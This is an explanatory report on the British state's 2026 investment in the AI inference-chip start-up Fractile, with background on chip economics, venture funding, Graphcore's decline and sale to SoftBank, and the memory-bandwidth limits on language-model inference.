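# The UK government's stake in the AI chip company Fractile

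## What AI chips are and how chip companies are paid for

Fractile is a British company, with offices in London and Bristol, that designs computer chips for running artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 11 November 2026 the British state bought shares in it through the Sovereign AI Venture Fund, a £500 million government fund for young AI companies, and the British Business Bank, the state-owned development bank. Private investors also bought shares in the same funding round. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts the round at more than £500 million and the company's value at more than £5 billion. EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) gives the founder's figure of $720 million for the round and a $7 billion valuation reported by Reuters. The government did not disclose how much of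 the money was public. Fractile had not yet sold a chip, and plans to ship its first in 2027. Ministers said they mainly wanted Britain to have its own AI hardware and depend less on overseas suppliers, and wanted British inventions to turn into companies, jobs and profits that stay in Britain.

### Training, inference and the GPU

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a file of many billions of numbers. In training, computers process large amounts of text or images and repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model predicts the material well. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. A developer trains a model over weeks or months, then pays for inference every time someone uses it. Fractile has chosen to focus on inference, which Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes as the fast-growing part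 of the market and the part that generates revenue.

Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, trillions of times over. The main chip in an ordinary computer, the central processing unit (CPU), carries out varied instructions quickly but does relatively few things at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers developed it for video games, where a chip can work out the colours of many dots on the screen at once. PBS News' *What are AI chips, and what’s so special about Nvidia’s?* (2026) describes the GPU's original role as supporting the CPU. The same design suits AI because most of the multiplications inside a model can also be done at the same time. The term "AI chip", or "AI accelerator", now covers both GPUs and chips built only for AI work, such as Google's TPU. Even fast arithmetic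 units often sit idle during inference while numbers arrive from memory, and Fractile's design aims to shorten that delay.

The American company Nvidia dominates this market. It reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% on a year earlier. Estimates of its market share vary. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) puts it at around 80% of high-end data centre chips. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (roughly "Nvidia's moat under siege"), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), puts it at about 90% of AI accelerators. *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says Nvidia supplies only about three-fifths of AI computing power.

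These numbers probably differ because they count different things. Google designs chips largely for its own use, so they add to the world's computing power without being sold on the ordinary market. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that share runs on its own TPUs. TPUs held by Google therefore make up close to a fifth of the world's stock. The other very large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. The 80 to 90% estimates are the better guide to the competition facing a start-up that plans to sell chips to any buyer.

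Nvidia's lead comes partly from its software. Its CUDA platform is a toolkit of ready-made code for programming GPUs, and Koh points out that a firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia, which makes switching a nuisance even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. Nvidia also has an advantage in supply. Huxiu reports that it has locked in advanced manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and releases a new design almost every year. A newcomer therefore has to beat the chip Nvidia is selling when the newcomer's chip is ready, which may be two or three generations newer than the Nvidia chip it studied at the start.

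A successful rival to Nvidia could still earn a lot. Nvidia's top chips sell for about $30,000 each, and it keeps roughly 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products, about 20 percentage points more than its closest competitor. Huxiu cites a count by Jon Peddie Research of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. Many of these are for inference, where a chip built for one narrow job might be cheaper or use less electricity than a general-purpose GPU. It is less clear that Nvidia is weak in inference, since Chen reported in June 2026 that its dominance was spreading from training deeper into inference. The market is growing so fast that it may have room for a newcomer anyway, but so far this is mostly a hope among investors, with little evidence from sales.

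### From a design to a working server

Engineers start designing a chip by describing in code what the circuit should do. They then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the description into a layout of billions of transistors and to check, by simulation, that the layout behaves as intended. Many chip companies, including Nvidia and Fractile, are fabless, meaning they design chips but don't own a factory.

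A foundry, a company that makes other firms' chips to order, prints the design layer by layer onto discs of silicon, each of which yields many chips. The memory usually comes from another company. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and sits beside the processor. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory on a shared base, with very fine wiring between them. The finished package goes onto a circuit board, and the board goes into a server with power supplies, cooling, network links and software that lets customers load and run a model.

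The designer pays for all of this. The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design*, an anonymous online guide, describes chip designers as the direct customers of the EDA vendors, foundries, memory makers and packaging houses. A shortage at any one of them can delay a chip that is otherwise ready. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that chip prices exclude the substantial cost of servers, clusters and buildings, and that a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it.

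Britain is strong in chip design. Arm, in Cambridge, designs processor technology that chip companies around the world license, though the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2016. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) counts chip design as a national strength, along with photonics (moving data with light instead of electric current) and compound semiconductors (chips made from materials such as gallium nitride). Britain has large factories in those last two fields, some run by the multinationals Seagate and Vishay, but these factories do not make advanced AI processors.

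Britain has no foundry that can make the most advanced chips. Those foundries are abroad, and the UK government says small firms find it hard to get access to them. It also says Britain is short of pilot-scale facilities, which are for the stage between a laboratory prototype and volume production. Britain does not make high-bandwidth memory or package AI processors in volume. It is stronger in building and running supercomputers, with experience of national machines in Bristol, Cambridge and Edinburgh. It is also strong in chip design, but the government expects the semiconductor industry to be 10,400 workers short by 2030 if the sector grows at 7% a year, with the worst shortage in design.

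So a successful British AI chip company would, for the foreseeable future, design chips and rely on foreign suppliers. The government acknowledges this, and says in the plan that it will not try to copy every part of the global supply chain. But relying on foreign suppliers limits what ministers can mean when they call a chip "sovereign".

### Why the money comes before the chip

A chip start-up has nothing to sell until it has done nearly all the work, which takes years, whereas a software start-up can release a rough product in a few months and charge for it.

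Wages are the first large cost. A hypothetical company that employs 300 people at an average of £150,000 a year each, including taxes, equipment and office space, would spend £45 million a year, or £180 million over four years, before making any chips. The engineers need licences for EDA software, which are so expensive that the UK government treats access to these tools as a barrier it should lower. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms, because designing every part of a chip from scratch would take too long.

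The chip designer then pays for a first production run, before knowing whether the chip works. The foundry must make a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip with light, and a set can cost tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced processes. If the chip has a serious fault, the designer must correct it, pay for new masks and wait some months for the next batch, while still paying its staff. A designer that expects large orders may also have to pay in advance to reserve foundry capacity and memory.

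Outsiders tend to forget the cost of software. Customers already run their models on Nvidia's tools and will not rewrite them for an unfamiliar supplier. So the start-up needs programs that translate existing models into instructions for the new chip, and these have to work well on the day the hardware arrives.

Nvidia, the incumbent, reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the same three months, about $100 million a day. All of Fractile's $720 million would cover roughly a week of that. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Nvidia's spending covers much more than designing a single chip, but Fractile has to sell to the same customers.

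Banks rarely lend on these terms, because the company has no revenue to pay interest with and few assets that a lender could seize. People in the industry call the period between the research grant and the first paying customer the "valley of death". Companies usually fund this period by selling shares to investors.

### Venture rounds, stakes and valuations

In a venture round, a young company creates new shares and sells them to investors, then uses the cash to pay for its next stage of work. Rounds are labelled by letter, with Series A coming early. Fractile's round in November 2026 was its Series C.

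The share price is based on an agreed valuation. In an invented example, a start-up's founders own all 8 million of its shares. Investors agree that the company is worth £80 million before they invest (the pre-money valuation), which makes each share worth £10. They put in £20 million and receive 2 million new shares. The company now has £20 million more in cash, so its post-money valuation is £100 million. The new investors own 20% of it and the founders own 80%. If the state supplied £2 million of the £20 million, it owns 2% of the company.

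Suppose the company later raises £100 million at a pre-money valuation of £300 million. Each share is then worth £30, and the state's 200,000 shares are worth £6 million, three times what it paid. Its stake falls from 2% to 1.5% because the company has issued new shares. To keep the same percentage, an investor must buy more shares in every round, and the rounds get bigger.

A valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody has paid £400 million for the invented company, and nobody may ever offer to. The valuation can also overstate what the company is worth, because venture investors often buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders and staff are paid if the company is sold for a low price.

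A minority stake is any holding below half the votes. Under British company law, a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can block certain major decisions, such as a change to the company's constitution. A shareholder with 2% cannot block any decision by voting. Small investors sometimes negotiate rights in a separate contract, such as a veto over a sale, so the percentage alone does not determine how much say they have.

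### What a state can do

A government that wants a chip company to succeed, and to stay, has four main tools.

| Tool | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Pay for research and prototypes that are too early for investors | Earn the taxpayer a share of later profits |
| Shares | Supply capital and let the taxpayer gain if the company grows | Stop a sale or a move abroad, if the stake is small and has no special rights |
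| Purchase orders | Give a company its first customer and a test in real use | Make the chip good enough for anyone else to buy |
| Takeover powers | Block a sale, or put conditions on it | Provide money or customers |

Britain now uses the first three on AI hardware at the same time. The UK government has set aside £120 million for innovation in the field, part of it for early-stage grants and prototypes. Sovereign AI buys shares, and the UK Sovereign AI Fund advertises that it matches the terms of private venture investors. Those terms make its money easy for a founder to accept, but they also leave the fund little room to ask for more control than a private investor would get.

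In December 2026, the government signed purchase contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). The contracts are an advance market commitment, which is a buyer's promise to purchase a product that does not exist yet if it meets a set standard once it is made.

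The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review the takeover of a sensitive company and block it if necessary, but only to deal with a risk to national security. Wanting to keep a promising company British-owned is not sufficient grounds, and a company that is running out of money may have no British buyer.

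## 2016 to 2024: Graphcore's rise, decline and sale to SoftBank

Ministers worried about foreign takeovers of British technology companies often cite Arm, the Cambridge chip designer. Virtually every smartphone uses Arm's processor architecture. Its shareholders sold the company to SoftBank in 2016 for about £24 billion. Conversions of that price vary. Caproasia, a financial news site, gives $29.2 billion, while Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore* gives €32 billion. SoftBank promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and to double its British staff within five years.

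SoftBank put Arm back on the stock market in September 2023. It chose Nasdaq in New York, although Rishi Sunak's government had lobbied for London. The offer price of $51 a share valued Arm at $54.5 billion, and SoftBank offered only about a tenth of the shares to outside investors. Arm still has its headquarters in Cambridge, but most of the gain in its value since 2016 has gone to SoftBank.

Graphcore, a Bristol company that investors once hoped would challenge Nvidia, was sold to SoftBank in 2024 because it was running out of money. SoftBank had also bought Arm, but Arm was profitable and its shareholders accepted a good offer. A government needs some way to influence a sale if it wants to prevent another like Arm's. Preventing an outcome like Graphcore's would require getting the company customers and capital years earlier, and even that may not work if the chip is wrong for the market.

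### A processor with its memory inside

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in 2016. They had been designing AI chips since 2011, according to Asia Economy's *SoftBank Challenges AI Business Investment This Time*. They called their processor the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), which differed from a GPU mainly in where it stored data.

A GPU for AI work keeps most of a model in DRAM, a dense and fairly cheap memory outside the processor. Graphcore relied on SRAM, which is faster and sits on the processor itself. Its second IPU, the GC200, came out in July 2020 and had 1,472 small processing cores. Each core had roughly 600 kilobytes of SRAM beside it, or about 900 megabytes in total across the chip.

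Before a program ran, Graphcore's software, Poplar, divided the model among the cores and gave each core the instructions for its piece. Each core then calculated with the numbers in its own memory. When all the cores had finished, they exchanged results and started the next round. Different cores could follow different instructions, whereas a GPU works best when large groups of its arithmetic units do the same thing at once.

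The benefit was memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore* gives a figure of 47.5 terabytes per second for this chip. The first version of Nvidia's A100, from the same year, reached about 1.6 terabytes per second from its external memory. BERT-Large, a Google language model from 2018, consists of about 340 million numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 680 megabytes and fit inside one IPU. The IPU could read them all once in about 14 millionths of a second, while the A100 would need more than 400 millionths. Real programs run well below these speeds, but a gap of around thirty times was enough to interest investors. Graphcore's chip was slightly behind in raw arithmetic speed, with 250 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision against the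 A100's 312 trillion.

SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte than DRAM. The GC200 measured 823 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that a foundry's equipment can print in one piece, so Graphcore could not simply add more memory. The A100 came with 40 gigabytes of DRAM, more than forty times as much memory as the GC200 held.

### Money in, and very little revenue

Graphcore raised money quickly in its first five years.

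| Date | Amount raised | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | $30 million | Not reported |
| July 2017 | $30 million | Not reported |
| November 2017 | $50 million | Not reported |
| December 2018 | $200 million | $1.7 billion |
| February 2020 | $150 million | About $1.95 billion |
| December 2020 | $222 million | About $2.8 billion |

These rounds add up to $682 million, consistent with the roughly $700 million given in most press reports. The backers included the venture firms Sequoia and Atomico, as well as Bosch, Samsung, Dell and Microsoft. Microsoft looked like the most useful backer because it could also be a customer. In November 2019 it began offering Graphcore's chips in preview on Azure, its cloud computing service.

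Large orders did not follow. In 2022, Graphcore had sales of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million, according to both SiliconANGLE (2024) and Alliance News' *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*. At today's price of about $30,000 each, $2.7 million would buy about 90 of Nvidia's top chips. At the 2022 rate of loss, all the money Graphcore had ever raised would have lasted less than three and a half years.

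Graphcore cut its staff by a fifth, to 494, and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea, according to a Reuters report quoted in insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024). Meta hired Graphcore's AI networking team in early 2023. In October 2023 Graphcore warned that it would need new capital within months. It needed the money by May 2024 to survive, according to TechRadar's *Japanese owner of Arm gets a bargain with Graphcore purchase*. By February 2024 the press was reporting that Graphcore was looking for a buyer and naming Arm, SoftBank and OpenAI as possibilities.

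### Why so few customers bought the chip

Graphcore's sales were already tiny in 2022. The United States introduced export controls on AI chips only in October that year, too late to explain much of the result. Graphcore pulled out of China in 2023 because of the controls, as DatacenterDynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore* reports. It had counted on China for much of its growth, so the loss damaged its prospects and probably put off new investors. Graphcore itself blamed the 2022 result on the wider economy and weaker demand for hardware. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the growth in Nvidia's data centre revenue, which rose by about 40% in the financial year to January 2023.

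The growth of language models is a better explanation, though its timing is also a problem. OpenAI published GPT-3, a model of 175 billion numbers, in May 2020, two months before Graphcore presented the GC200. At two bytes per number, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which would fill the on-chip memory of about 390 GC200s or the external memory of nine A100s. Graphcore's chips could also use DRAM elsewhere in the server, but it was much slower, and fast memory was what made the IPU attractive. But few customers ran models that large in 2021 or 2022, and many popular models of the time were small enough for a handful of IPUs. The memory limit therefore better explains why the boom after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 failed to rescue Graphcore than why the company had so few customers in the first place.

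Software probably mattered more in those earlier years. Each core could directly use only the code and data that fitted into its own 600 kilobytes of memory, so somebody had to divide every model into very small pieces and plan the exchanges between them. Poplar was meant to do this automatically, and it supported PyTorch, the toolkit that most AI researchers use. This could be enough for a well-known model, but a customer with an unusual one was more likely to need help from Graphcore's engineers at a time when the company was laying engineers off.

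The cloud company HyperAI is the clearest case on record. Its chief executive, Andrew Foe, believed in 2021 that Graphcore might be superior to Nvidia. Techzine reports that HyperAI then could not get technical support and, like many others, became an Nvidia partner instead. In March 2024 HyperAI also accused Graphcore of going back on a partnership and of denying the sale of a product that HyperAI had already received. These are one side's claims in a commercial dispute, and a single customer cannot show how common the problem was. Still, the account is consistent with the layoffs, and it suggests that the job cuts caused by poor sales could have reduced sales further by making the product harder to use.

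Graphcore's 2022 product, the Bow, was a GC200 bonded to a second piece of silicon that improved its power supply. It ran at a higher clock speed but had the same cores and the same amount of memory. That year Nvidia released the H100, which was roughly three times as fast as its A100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Buyers will put up with unfamiliar software for a chip that is several times better at their own work. Graphcore could offer that for some models, but not for enough of them. *SoftBank buys Graphcore*, written at the time of the sale by David Harold, an analyst at Jon Peddie Research, also attributes the low sales to weak execution and a poor fit with the market.

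Toon instead blamed a lack of investment, an explanation that has some merit. Venture capital became much scarcer in 2022, just when Graphcore needed a larger round than any before, and Nvidia was spending more than $7 billion a year on research and development. The American company Groq, which was also founded in 2016 and also built its chip around SRAM, was still able to raise late-stage money. In August 2024, a month after Graphcore's sale, it raised $640 million at a valuation of $2.8 billion, the same as Graphcore's peak.

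But Groq, unlike Graphcore, had started running popular language models on its own chips and selling the answers over the internet, so its customers never had to program the chips. Developers could see for themselves that the service was fast. Graphcore had spent almost as much as Groq had raised by then, or perhaps more, but could point to few users. The shortage of capital explains why Graphcore had to sell in 2024, but it is a weaker explanation for why sales were only $2.7 million in 2022, when the company had already spent several hundred million dollars.

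### The public order that Graphcore did not get

In March 2023 the British government announced about £900 million for two projects that would make it a large buyer of AI chips. One was an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations per second. The other was the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers, start-ups and public bodies. Graphcore appealed to ministers to spend part of the money on British chips.

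The UK government bought American chips for its AI Research Resource. The largest machine in the programme, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million and contains 5,448 Nvidia processors. It is on the edge of Bristol, Graphcore's home city. A second machine, Dawn in Cambridge, uses Intel GPUs in Dell servers.

There were decent reasons for this. Graphcore's IPU chips worked with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, while climate models and much other scientific software need 64-bit numbers. Engineers also rate exascale machines by their 64-bit calculations, so the IPU was a poor candidate for the exascale project. It was a more plausible candidate for the AI Research Resource, but most of the researchers who would use that already had code that ran on Nvidia's chips. Filling Isambard-AI with IPUs would have given them a machine that many could not easily use, from a supplier that might not exist in two years.

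Suppose the government had spent 5% of Isambard-AI's cost, about £11 million ($14 million), on a separate Graphcore system. That order would have been worth five times the company's total sales in 2022. Researchers would have had a reason to write software for the IPU, and Graphcore would have had a national laboratory to show to other buyers. But $14 million would have covered less than a month of Graphcore's losses at the 2022 rate, and the chip would still have had only 900 megabytes of memory. A public order of any sensible size therefore seems unlikely to have saved the company by 2023. An order in 2019 or 2020, when the IPU was competitive and the company had cash, might have done more good. Ministers signed purchase contracts for unfinished British AI chips in December 2026, more than two years after Graphcore's sale.

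The National Semiconductor Strategy, which the government published in May 2023, offered Graphcore little. It promised up to £200 million between 2023 and 2025 and up to £1 billion over ten years, to build on British strengths in research, chip design and compound semiconductors. The plans included shared facilities for making prototypes, cheaper access to design software, training, and an incubator for new chip companies. Ministers decided not to compete with the European Union or the United States, whose programme was worth about $52 billion, in subsidising large factories.

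That choice was sensible given Britain's budget, and a five-person start-up could have used much of what the strategy offered. But Graphcore had several hundred staff and its own design tools, and it had already put two generations of chip into production. It needed hundreds of millions of pounds and a large first customer. The strategy's £1 billion averages £100 million a year for the whole industry, while Graphcore alone lost about £165 million in 2022.

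### What SoftBank paid, and who received it

Toon announced the sale on 11 July 2024. SoftBank took all of the shares, and Graphcore kept its name and its Bristol headquarters, with further offices in Cambridge, London, Gdansk in Poland and Hsinchu in Taiwan (Toon, 2024, *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute*). Toon called the deal "a great outcome for our company".

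Neither side disclosed the price, and published figures vary. AnandTech's *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* (2024) cites $400 million from EE Times and $500 million from the BBC. Harold gives about $520 million. Bloomberg and the Financial Times, both citing people familiar with the matter, reported about $600 million. Toon told reporters that $500 million was inaccurate but did not give the right number. Even the highest figure is about $100 million less than investors had put in, and the figures range from 14% to 21% of the December 2020 valuation.

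The way the proceeds were shared also suggests that SoftBank paid less than investors had put in. Toon confirmed to Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, that employees who held ordinary shares through stock options and similar awards would receive nothing. Holders of preferred shares, including Sequoia, Atomico, Molten Ventures and Pitango, had to be paid first. If they had a right to get back roughly the $700 million that investors had paid in, a price of $600 million would have left nothing for ordinary shareholders. Toon said he would receive a payout but did not say how much. Graphcore did not comment when Sifted asked whether SoftBank had paid less than the total invested.

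Start-ups pay engineers partly in shares because they cannot match the salaries at Nvidia or Google. An engineer in Bristol who saw colleagues get nothing for their shares after eight years has good reason to ask the next start-up for more cash, or to join a large American company.

The government had a chance to stop the deal, but Toon said that ministers had approved it after a national security review and that the merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, had also cleared it. A veto on security grounds would have been hard to justify, since SoftBank is from Japan, a friendly country, and had owned Arm for eight years. By July 2024 Graphcore was almost out of money and had no British buyer in sight, so without the sale it would probably have become insolvent and its engineers would have scattered.

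### Graphcore under SoftBank

Asia Economy suggested at the time of the deal that SoftBank was buying Graphcore more for its design team of about 400 people than for the IPU. SoftBank's actions since then support that reading. It has spent heavily on Graphcore's staff and offices, and its executives have talked about new chips that Graphcore is helping to develop.

SoftBank has also built a group of chip companies around Graphcore. In March 2025 it agreed to buy Ampere, an American designer of server processors, for $6.5 billion. The purchase would bring in around 1,000 engineers, according to SoftBank Group's *Toward the ASI Era*. SoftBank now reports Arm, Graphcore and Ampere as one business segment, AI Computing, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Graphcore is by far the smallest purchase of the three.

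Graphcore's British workforce has started to recover. CompTrack's *GRAPHCORE LIMITED* lists 342 employees, and shows net assets of only £8 million at the end of 2024. In October 2025 Toon announced that SoftBank's money would double the British workforce to around 750, mostly in skilled engineering jobs. That would exceed Graphcore's worldwide workforce before its cuts, which was roughly 620 if cutting a fifth of staff left 494.

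The same announcement, *Graphcore to invest £1bn in India, creating 500 semiconductor jobs* (Toon, 2025), was mainly about Bengaluru, where Graphcore plans to spend up to £1 billion over ten years on an engineering campus. The 500 jobs cover much of the work of designing a chip, including its logic, physical layout and testing. According to Outlook Business' *Graphcore to Invest $1.3Bn in India, Opens First Bengaluru Office*, Toon wanted to fill them within two years, and TSMC would continue to manufacture the chips. The campus opened on 6 May 2026. *Graphcore's Bengaluru Campus opens its doors* (Gandhi, 2026) describes a ribbon-cutting with Lindy Cameron, the British High Commissioner to India, as a guest.

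If both plans succeed, about 40% of the combined British and Indian workforce will be in India. The 500 jobs are not all a loss to Britain, which is short of chip designers, and an independent Graphcore with enough money might well have hired in Bengaluru too. But SoftBank now makes that choice, and Graphcore has published a ten-year spending figure for India and none for Britain.

On 10 April 2026 Graphcore issued a single new share to SoftBank for $457 million, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site citing CNBC. That is about two thirds of what venture investors put into Graphcore before the sale, and close to the price SoftBank reportedly paid for the whole company. A person familiar with both companies told CNBC that more funding would follow during the year. By August 2026 the AI Computing segment's loss had widened as research spending rose at Arm, Graphcore and Ampere,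 according to a CNBC report carried by the investment platform Webull.

Toon's complaint about investment looks stronger now that Graphcore's new owner evidently thinks a serious attempt at an AI chip costs far more than Graphcore ever had in a single year. SoftBank can also offer what venture investors could not, including Arm's designs and a possible first customer through Stargate, its $500 billion plan with OpenAI and Oracle to build data centres in the United States.

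The results of this spending are not yet public. In SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2026), held in February 2026, Arm's chief financial officer, Jason Child, confirmed that Arm and Graphcore were working together and pointed to Graphcore's experience in designing AI processors. SoftBank was paying Arm about $200 million a quarter, partly for designs for a series of AI chips. But Child said the group would announce a product only once it had working samples and orders that customers could not cancel, and he cited shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity as reasons for caution. He gave no details when asked whether the chips were meant for Stargate.

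If the processors go into American data centres, engineers in Bristol will have helped to design chips that earn profits for a Japanese group. Britain would keep skilled jobs and the taxes on them, much more than it would have kept after an insolvency. It would gain computing capability of its own only if someone installed the chips in Britain.

SoftBank's investment also gives the newer British chip companies another rival. Harold (2026), in *Europe's AI chip moment*, points out that Graphcore has years of experience with chips, software and customers that start-ups such as Fractile lack, and that it may have learned from its setbacks.

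## 2022 to May 2026: Fractile and the design of its chip

Walter Goodwin founded Fractile in 2022 while he was a doctoral student at Oxford's Robotics Institute, according to Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026). He was betting that AI systems would become so capable that the time they took to answer would be the main limit on their usefulness.

The company worked without publicity for two years. In July 2024 it announced that it had raised $15 million in a seed round, an early sale of shares. Kindred Capital, the NATO Innovation Fund and Oxford Science Enterprises jointly led the round (Fractile, 2024). Hermann Hauser, a co-founder of Acorn, the computer company from which Arm grew, also invested. Kahn (2024) reported in *Startup with ‘radical’ concept for AI chips emerges from stealth* that Fractile then had 14 employees and had not made a test chip.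 Pat Gelsinger, who had just left as chief executive of Intel, invested his own money in January 2025.

A co-founder of Fractile left in 2024 over concerns about links to China, according to people who spoke to Pratty (2026) for *Chip maker Fractile to invest £100m in UK operations*. Fractile said the co-founder had left "to pursue other technical and business interests".

In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Fractile would spend £100 million in London and Bristol over three years. Computing's *Fractile announces £100m expansion amid wider push for UK AI leadership* describes a new site in Bristol where engineers will build the chips into larger systems and test software. By then Fractile had raised only about $40 million (£30 million), including $22.5 million that Sifted reported that month. The company did not reply when Pratty asked where the £100 million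 would come from.

On 13 May, Fractile raised $220 million (about £163 million). The American venture firms Accel, Factorial Funds and Founders Fund led the round, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI chip startup Fractile raises $220M* (2026). *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the company's valuation in that round at roughly $1 billion, and *Fractile's $720M Series C Funds UK AI Chip for 2027 Launch* (Hart, 2026) puts it at $1.1 billion. If Hart's figure includes the new cash, the investors received about a fifth of the company. By June, Fractile had more than 100 staff, according to its job advert *Developer Experience Engineer* (2026), and was also hiring in San Francisco and Taipei.

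### Why memory limits the speed of text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip multiplies its current data by the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. There are too many weights to store next to the arithmetic units, so the chip has to fetch them from memory again for every token. It cannot work ahead, because each token depends on the one before.

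Reading a user's question is easier than writing the answer, because the chip can process all the words of the question together and use each weight it fetches for many multiplications. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) calls the reading phase "prefill" and the writing phase "decode". The arithmetic units usually limit the speed of prefill, while the memory limits decode.

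For one user, this gives a simple ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose that a model reads 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, and that the chip's memory supplies 20 terabytes per second. Each read takes five thousandths of a second, so the user gets at most 200 tokens per second. If each weight takes up one byte, each token requires about 200 billion operations. A chip that can do 10,000 trillion operations per second would finish them in a 250th of the time it takes to read the weights. A company profile on the jobs site of 8VC, one of Fractile's investors, also says that moving the weights takes a few hundred times longer than the calculations.

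Many large models are "mixture of experts" models, which divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. A hypothetical model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory but might read only 100 gigabytes per token, so a chip designer has to provide a lot of memory capacity as well as bandwidth.

Goodwin's target is about 1,200 tokens per second. In a blog post that BusinessCloud quotes, he says that models already write up to 100 million tokens to solve the hardest problems and typically run at about 40 tokens per second. Writing 100 million tokens takes 29 days at that speed and 23 hours at 1,200 tokens per second. If each token requires reading 100 gigabytes, Goodwin's target would need 120 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

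### Many users and long contexts

Companies that run models usually group requests from several users into a batch, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch. But each user has a separate key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, and the chip must read each cache separately. The cache grows with the context, the text the model has to take into account.

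The table continues the example of 100 gigabytes of weights and 20 terabytes per second. It assumes that every user needs the same weights and that the cache is 1 gigabyte for a short context and 10 gigabytes for a long one.

| Users in the batch | Context | Data read per step | Most tokens per second for each user | Most tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 101 GB | 198 | 198 |
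| 50 | Short | 150 GB | 133 | 6,667 |
| 1 | Long | 110 GB | 182 | 182 |
| 50 | Long | 600 GB | 33 | 1,667 |

With short contexts, serving 50 users slows each of them by a third but produces 34 times as much text from the same chip, and the cost of each token falls accordingly. With long contexts the gain is much smaller. The total can never pass 2,000 tokens per second with any number of users, because each new user adds another 10 gigabytes to read. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) explains that a larger batch increases the number of operations per byte of weights but not per byte of cache.

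The calculation is more complicated for mixture-of-experts models, because fifty users' tokens will use different experts. The chip may therefore have to read most of the model at each step instead of a tenth of it.

An operator can also split a model across several chips, which read their shares at the same time. The hypothetical trillion-weight model would need at least four GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each. Their combined memory bandwidth would be 80 terabytes per second, enough in theory to generate 800 tokens per second for one user. But the chips must exchange small messages many times per token, and Ma and Patterson point out that the delay on each message then matters more than the network's capacity. Software can also raise the maximum speed by drafting several tokens ahead, which the model then checks in a single read of its weights.

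The 40 tokens per second that Goodwin quotes is therefore partly a commercial choice. Operators could already offer faster answers by running smaller batches, at a higher price per token. Fractile's chip would be valuable if it made fast answers cheap, and a speed measured with only one user on the machine would be little evidence of that. Customers would also need work that has to be done in sequence, since they can often finish a large job sooner by splitting it among many copies of a model.

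### HBM, SRAM and stacked DRAM

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the usual way to get more data to the chip. Each stack contains up to 16 DRAM chips, connected by copper running vertically through them, and sits less than a tenth of a millimetre from the processor. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 in an ordinary memory module, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*. Under the industry standard, those lines carry about 2 terabytes per second. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung has shown a stack that holds 36 gigabytes and reaches 3.3 terabytes per second. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has eight HBM4 stacks, so the 20 terabytes per second in the example is roughly what a single leading GPU has today.

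All of those data lines have to cross the edge of the processor, which has a limited length. The circuits that drive the signals take up tens of square millimetres of each chip, according to *DeepStack* (2026), and the technology site HotHardware says they often use hundreds of watts in the largest packages. HBM is also getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson find that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025 while ordinary DRAM got cheaper, though the price of all memory jumped in 2026.

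Chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth for many years. Ma and Patterson calculate that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17 times. Goodwin told the Financial Times that chip performance had grown about a millionfold in 25 years and memory bandwidth only 40 times. He is probably counting different kinds of arithmetic and memory from Ma and Patterson. The gap is widening on either count, but by Ma and Patterson's figures it grew less than fivefold in a decade.

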